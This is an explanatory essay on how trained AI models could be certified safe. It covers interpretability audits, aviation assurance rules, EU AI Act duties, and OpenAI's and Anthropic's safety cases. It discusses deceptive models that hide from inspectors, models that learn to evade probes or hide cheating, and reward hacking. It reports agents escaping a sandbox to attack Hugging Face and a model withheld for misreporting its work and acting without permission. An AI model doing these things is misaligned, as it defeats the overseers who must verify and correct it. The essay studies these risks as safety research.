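*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means understanding some part of a model well, such as what one attention component does, and researchers can choose a part that looks promising. Worst-case transparency means being able to answer questions about the entire model, such as whether anything in it searches for plans. Finding that one component is harmless doesn't answer such a question, because the search could be in another component or in how several components interact.

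Most safety claims are worst-case claims. In 2022, when nearly all interpretability work was best-case, Hubinger argued that auditing games are a good way to make progress, because an investigator who doesn't know what is hidden has to consider the whole model. AuditBench suggests that worst-case questions are still hard.

He expects deceptive models to be the most difficult case. He calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is trying to manipulate it; being able to say false things is not enough. Such a model might avoid detection without knowing how the inspectors' tools work. For instance, it could commit itself to behaving as intended until something very unusual happened, and otherwise hardly think about it. Inspectors would then find little sign of deception in its ordinary activity.

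Even if a tool works perfectly on every model except deceptive ones, inspectors can't tell whether to trust its result unless they can tell whether the model is deceptive. Hubinger suspects that the only way to establish worst-case properties of deceptive models is to understand how they are trained. With good enough tools, researchers might see during training that a model is planning to evade them.

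Hubinger also suggests looking for something a model needs before it can become deceptive, such as the ability to plan far ahead. If developers could keep the model from gaining that ability at any point in training, they would not have to detect deception itself. The argument fails if a model can become deceptive without the ability, and he notes that even a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself.

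No experiment has yet confirmed his suspicion about deceptive models. AuditBench doesn't test it, because its models learned concealment from examples that researchers supplied, rather than by working out how to evade an inspector. Cryptographic results give a more general reason for caution, since they show that, under standard assumptions, a trainer could hide some behaviours in a model that no feasible examination can detect.

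### Making models easier to understand

A finished model might be easier to inspect if developers set out to make it legible. *Transparency Trichotomy* compares three approaches from Hubinger's work. Developers can inspect a model after training, reward it for being transparent during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the start.

Inspection has mostly depended on human judgement. For example, researchers examined 64 features in the first layer of an image classifier and judged that 28 were filters of a familiar type. This takes a lot of labour, so it will be hard to extend to large models unless somebody automates it.

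Architecture can help, but a clear layout doesn't guarantee that each part does what its label suggests. *Transparency Trichotomy* gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with a component called the value network. The name describes what its designers wanted it to calculate, but nothing in the training ensures that it calculates only that. A legible design can also become too large to follow, as Lipton's linear models do when they have too many inputs. In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025), a more recent attempt, most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections to trace. An inspector still has to work out what the remaining connections do together.

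Rewarding transparency during training requires a way to measure it. Any simple measure will be imperfect, and training may produce models that score well without being easier to understand. Hubinger gives the example of a tool that reports whether a model cares about gold coins. If developers add a penalty to the loss whenever the tool reports that it does, training might remove that interest, or it might produce a model that still cares about gold coins in a way the tool can't detect. In either case, the loss would fall and the tool would report that the model doesn't care about gold coins.

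A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* argues that all three approaches share a deeper problem, which is that nobody knows what kind of understanding would be enough to rule out bad behaviour. Researchers could correctly identify every filter in a network and still not notice that the filters together carry out a search. The author largely agrees but thinks the choice of approach affects what kind of understanding to look for.

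Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what models learn. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a model training on mathematics written in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the style. Goodfire breaks the gradient for each example into components with labels such as "pirate speech", so that developers can choose which to keep. Deleting a component doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says it has other methods that avoid this problem, and that it looks for methods that don't work against gradient descent.

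Goodfire's proposal includes an answer to the objection about gold coins. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is making something up. Training a model to score well on a probe of its own activity can change that activity until the probe stops working. Goodfire instead runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes the trained model's answers, so the score depends only on those answers. Goodfire reports that this reduced invented statements over billions of tokens of training. The probe also still worked on the trained model, which surprised the company.

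This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own experiments on one type of fault. A model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy fails to detect. Goodfire agrees that developers would have to test such methods extensively before using them on the most advanced models. It also suggests using tools that need little computing power in training and keeping different, more thorough ones for the final examination. The two sets of tools may not be fully independent, because many current tools share the same assumptions about how models represent information. A model that evades one may therefore evade the others.

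A certifier should therefore ask which tools the developers used during training. When a probe finds nothing wrong with a model, that is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for satisfying the probe than if the probe had no part in training. The finished weights don't come with this information, so the certifier has to get it from the training record.

### How much a passed check is worth

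Suppose a checker passes every good model and 5 per cent of bad ones. It might seem that a model that passes has only a 5 per cent chance of being bad. The real chance depends on how often training produces bad models. If b is that proportion and m is the proportion of bad models that the checker misses, then

share of passing models that are bad = b × m / (b × m + 1 − b)

If 900 of 1,000 training runs produce a bad model, the checker passes all 100 good models and 45 of the bad ones, so 31 per cent of the 145 models that pass are bad. If only 100 of the runs produce a bad model, the same checker passes all 900 good models and 5 bad ones, so about 0.6 per cent of the models that pass are bad. Every model that passes gets the same certificate in both cases.

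A better checker reduces the difference. If 90 per cent of runs produce bad models, the checker can miss only about one bad model in 900 if no more than 1 per cent of the passing models are to be bad. Adding a second check that also misses 5 per cent of bad models would cut the share of bad models among those that pass both to about 2 per cent, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the two checks relied on the same assumptions, they might miss the same models, and the second would add very little.

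Current methods for detecting the kind of fault in AuditBench are much less reliable than this checker. The best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. If a checker missed bad models at that rate and passed every good one, about 4 per cent of the models it passed would be bad when one training run in ten goes wrong, and 79 per cent when nine in ten do.

A sound verifier, by contrast, never passes a model that violates the specification, so its proof holds for that model even if every other model from the same training process fails. For properties without such a proof, the certifier also needs an estimate of b, which one model can't provide. Evidence could come from repeated runs with different seeds, earlier models made in the same way, or simulated environments like Kalai's.

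## What do certification rules and developers' safety cases cover today?

Aviation regulators have approved safety-critical software for decades, and they are now writing rules for software that is trained rather than programmed. Their existing method relies on tracing every line of code to the reason it exists, and nobody can do this for each weight in a trained model.

### Tracing code to requirements

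The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. Under it, developers turn requirements for the aircraft into requirements for the software, refine these into more detailed ones, and write code. They record what each requirement or piece of code implements at the level above. Testers base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run.

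Suppose software is required to sound a warning below 500 feet unless the landing gear is down. The code checks two conditions, the height and the gear. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here. The warning sounds at 400 feet with the gear up, stays silent at 600 feet with the gear up, and stays silent at 400 feet with the gear down.

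The trace also runs from the code back to the requirements. If a reviewer finds a line that silences the warning on Sundays, and no test based on the requirements runs it, the developers have to find the missing requirement or delete the line. For the most critical software, they also have to account for any machine code the compiler added that doesn't correspond to the source.

Nobody writes a requirement for a weight to be 1.2 instead of 0.5, so a reviewer can't trace the weight to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run also becomes almost useless. The two-input model is one line of code, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single test with both inputs equal to 3 runs all of it. All three versions of the model pass that test, although they give different outputs for (1, −1). Similarly, a few tests might switch each of the 300 ReLUs in a larger network both on and off, but they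 would try only a few of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

The old method still works for the code that loads the weights and multiplies them. Only the weights need something new.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its answer learning assurance. EASA's *Concept Paper* on machine learning, now in its second issue, describes a sequence of work that runs roughly as follows:

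1. Write requirements for the trained component, including its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions it has to work in.
2. Collect data, check that it represents this domain, and keep the test data separate from the training data.
3. Choose the architecture, training algorithm and settings, record the reasons, and train the model.
4. Verify the trained model.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify the converted version.
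6. Check the whole component against the original requirements.

The operational design domain has taken over much of the trace's role. If the domain for the two-input model contains only equal inputs, all three versions are acceptable, and the engineers must ensure that the aircraft never supplies unequal ones. If the domain includes unequal inputs, the training data doesn't represent it, and the developers should discover this at step 2, before training. They can discover it there only if somebody thought to include unequal inputs in the domain.

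EASA's name for step 4, "learning process verification", is misleading because most of the step examines the trained model. The applicant measures the model's performance on the test data, then checks that small changes to the input don't change the output too much and that the model still works in adverse conditions. For small networks, verifiers like Reluplex could supply some of this evidence. Other objectives concern the training procedure, and the applicant has to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm and show that training is reproducible. Both are useful, but a reproducible procedure can still produce a model with the same fault every time.

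Step 5 addresses a problem that TorchLean raised, which is that the verified model may differ slightly from the one that runs. EASA's guidance treats the trained model and the converted one as separate objects, each with its own evidence.

The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force. In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The notice is a proposal for public comment and doesn't bind applicants. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as a generic framework that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply to the separate fields of aviation. The notice covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level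 2), so even the most developed scheme for certifying learned software doesn't yet cover systems that act alone.

### What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Since August 2025, separate duties under the AI Act have applied to developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is a property of the training run rather than the finished model.

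The main duties cover all four things a certifier might examine. The Act exempts some open-source models from the duties marked "all developers".

| Object | What the developer must do | Which developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Document the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them | All developers |
| Training run | Document where the data came from, how it was selected, and the computing and time used | All developers |
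| Finished model | Document the results of evaluations | All developers |
| Finished model | Evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Systemic risk only |
| System in use | Track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack | Systemic risk only |

The technical documentation must also state "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer can meet this requirement by describing the loss or the reward. The developer doesn't have to say whether the finished model has a learned objective of its own, or what that objective is, and at present nobody could determine this for a large model.

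Regulators can request the documentation, but the Act doesn't require developers to get their approval before releasing a general-purpose model. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must show its evidence before it can sell.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories must provide a report on each model with systemic risk. The report must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the topics on which it should refuse. It must also describe how the model was trained, give evaluation results, and explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Signatories are expected to bring in independent evaluators except in some cases, such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be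 safe enough.

That is much of the material a good argument needs. The code comes close to requiring an explanation of why this training would produce the intended behaviour, but a developer could satisfy most of it by describing the training and reporting test scores without connecting the two.

Legal duties also tend to apply to a model once people can use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets EU and California requirements, applies its systemic risk assessment to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

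### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

Events in 2026 made this look too late. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

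OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, turned this into a general policy that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI instead applies the idea to the decision to continue training a model that may never be deployed. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

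The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. They don't cover pretraining either. If Wang and colleagues are right about emergent misalignment, a model can already represent a malicious character when pretraining ends, so the safety case for reinforcement learning would start with a model that needs its own safety evidence.

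Several of the measures concern what training rewards. People and AI agents review the datasets and repair faulty tasks so the model can't get a high score by cheating. Developers adjust the graders, the programs that score the model's answers, to penalise attempts to exploit the test. The graders should not see the model's written reasoning. The Indian Express says this is meant to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring. As with Hubinger's gold coins, grading the reasoning could teach the model to hide its cheating.

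Developers also measure alignment on checkpoints during training and track whether the model can tell that it is being tested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants thresholds that block a run if the model recognizes tests too often.

OpenAI also wants a training record that nobody can alter. It would keep transcripts of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use in write-once storage, which protects investigators against mistakes and later edits. Outsiders would still have to trust OpenAI that the transcripts were complete. Technical proofs about a training run try to remove the need for that trust.

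*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines by Bu (卜), gives the fullest account of how OpenAI would approve a run. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk and writes a dissent, to which the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a fact that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company has to be ready to pause all training that relied on the case.

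That last condition is perhaps the best part of the proposal, because few of the other schemes specify so clearly what should happen when the argument stops being true.

By November, OpenAI said it had put some of this into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. A central system can stop such a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but reaching that decision can take much longer. In August, OpenAI's targets were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a concern, and to pause the activity if staff couldn't dismiss a serious alert within another 30. If those targets still hold, an agent could continue for about an hour after OpenAI notices a concern.

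### Anthropic's evidence about a finished model

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July and has since followed with Opus 5.5, summarises evaluations the company ran before release. The summary bases its argument about alignment on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

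The argument doesn't depend on how Anthropic trained either model, but it does depend on three other things. First, Anthropic has to be right about Fable 5, because any mistake there carries over to its conclusion about Opus 5. Second, the comparison of overall capability must not hide a particular dangerous skill at which Opus 5 is better. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that models with similar averages can differ a lot on narrower measures. Third, the tests must be able to reveal any new fault.

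An outside reader questioned that last point for an earlier model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but raises three concerns. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning that it doesn't write down. The card may underestimate how often the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

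The concern about evaluators is the most damaging, because extra checks add little if they all miss the same faults. OpenAI may face a similar difficulty. It tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, so a weakness that none of its models can find will go unnoticed. This matters less for containment as long as the attackers are at least as capable as the model being contained.

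### Who checks the claims

Most of these claims still come from the company that benefits if they are true. The table separates claims about training from claims about the model and shows who currently judges each one.

| Claim | What it is about | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| The data and graders don't reward cheating | Training algorithm and data | OpenAI's training team, a dissenting colleague and senior leaders |
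| The transcripts of agents are unaltered | Training record | OpenAI, with access for auditors |
| A model in training can't reach the live internet | Computers around the run | OpenAI, using its own models as attackers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra is not aligned well enough to release | Finished model | OpenAI |
| Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties | Finished model | Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to move a model to the next stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. The word "may" gives the company considerable discretion. The September guidelines are firmer, since they call for auditors to have enough access to check that the safety case is valid.

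*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies. All three developers said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. Like AI developers, aircraft manufacturers produce most of their own safety evidence, but an agency with the power to refuse certification examines that evidence before passengers board.

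Self-assessment can still lead a developer to withhold a model. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Tests of the finished model revealed both problems. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model, so the safety case for the next candidate should mention Astra's failure.

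### Training stories

Precautions and test results may not amount to an argument that a system is safe. In 2021, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* by Hubinger proposed a format, called a training story, that requires developers to write the argument down. The training goal describes the model that developers want, including how it should work inside. The training rationale explains why they expect the training procedure to produce that model rather than another that scores equally well. *Notes on "How do we become confident*, a reader's summary of the post, describes the format as a way to both flesh out and evaluate proposals for training safe systems.

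For the agent in CoinRun, the training goal might be "an agent that recognises the coin and heads for it". The rationale might be "only the coin gives reward, and training selects agents that collect more reward". Writing the rationale out exposes a gap, because an agent that always goes right collects just as much reward if the coin is always at the right-hand end. A developer who noticed this could move the coin in some levels and add that to the rationale. Without a stated goal, the developer would have nothing to compare "go right" with.

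Hubinger wants a training goal specific enough to distinguish the two agents, though it doesn't have to cover every weight. "An agent that collects the coin in the training levels" isn't specific enough, because it describes only behaviour, and both agents fit it. For modular addition, "a network that places the numbers on circles and adds the angles" would be specific enough to exclude the Pizza algorithm.

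The rationale can include tests during training. *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* repeats an example from Hubinger's post, in which developers nudge training away from models that pursue goals as agents. They use transparency tools mostly to check that the nudge is sufficient, and they halt the run if they find signs of such a model. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, written in 2022, uses the format to describe other researchers' proposals for safe AI. It warns that neither Hubinger nor those researchers had endorsed the result, so it illustrates the format more reliably than it represents their views.

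OpenAI's guidelines can be rewritten as a training story, though the company didn't present them as one. The training goal would be a model that does tasks without cheating, stays within its permissions and reports honestly on what it did. This goal describes only behaviour, so it fits both a model that asks for permission because it treats the user's authority as a limit and one that asks because it expects a monitor to be watching. The two would behave alike in every monitored run. OpenAI evidently knows about this problem, since it wants to track whether models recognise tests, but a threshold on test recognition can detect only one symptom of the wrong model and doesn't describe the right one.

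The training rationale would be that reviewers have removed tasks that reward cheating, that graders penalise the cheating that remains, and that smaller runs and earlier checkpoints behaved well. This half has considerably more evidence, since reviewers can look into each claim and the checkpoints provide measurements. However, most of the evidence concerns whether training has produced good behaviour so far, and much less of it concerns why. The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer could train a successor to a released model without foreseeing that the successor would be less honest. The failure doesn't refute the rationale, because OpenAI published the guidelines on the day the failure became public and may not have followed all of them for that model.

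One part of the guidelines could provide some of the "why". Bu reports that after a serious incident, researchers would look for its cause in the training dynamics, using resampling or ablation experiments, which leave out one ingredient at a time to see whether the fault disappears. Betley and colleagues' control experiments with insecure code worked in a similar way. OpenAI also says it would publish the conclusions so that other developers could use them in their own rationales.

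Much of OpenAI's safety case concerns sandboxes, monitors and automatic pauses, which are meant to limit the harm if training produces the wrong model and belong to neither half of a training story. In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when alignment is less certain, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models gain access to the world. This is sensible, and claims about containment are much easier to test than claims about what a model has learned. But containment weakens once the model leaves the sandbox, and the safety case then depends on the two halves of the training story, which have less support.

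Thezvi thinks the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but he doubts that all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that the documents rely on listing specific problems. A developer can list the known ways a run can go wrong and address each one, and the case will look complete to anyone with the same list in mind.
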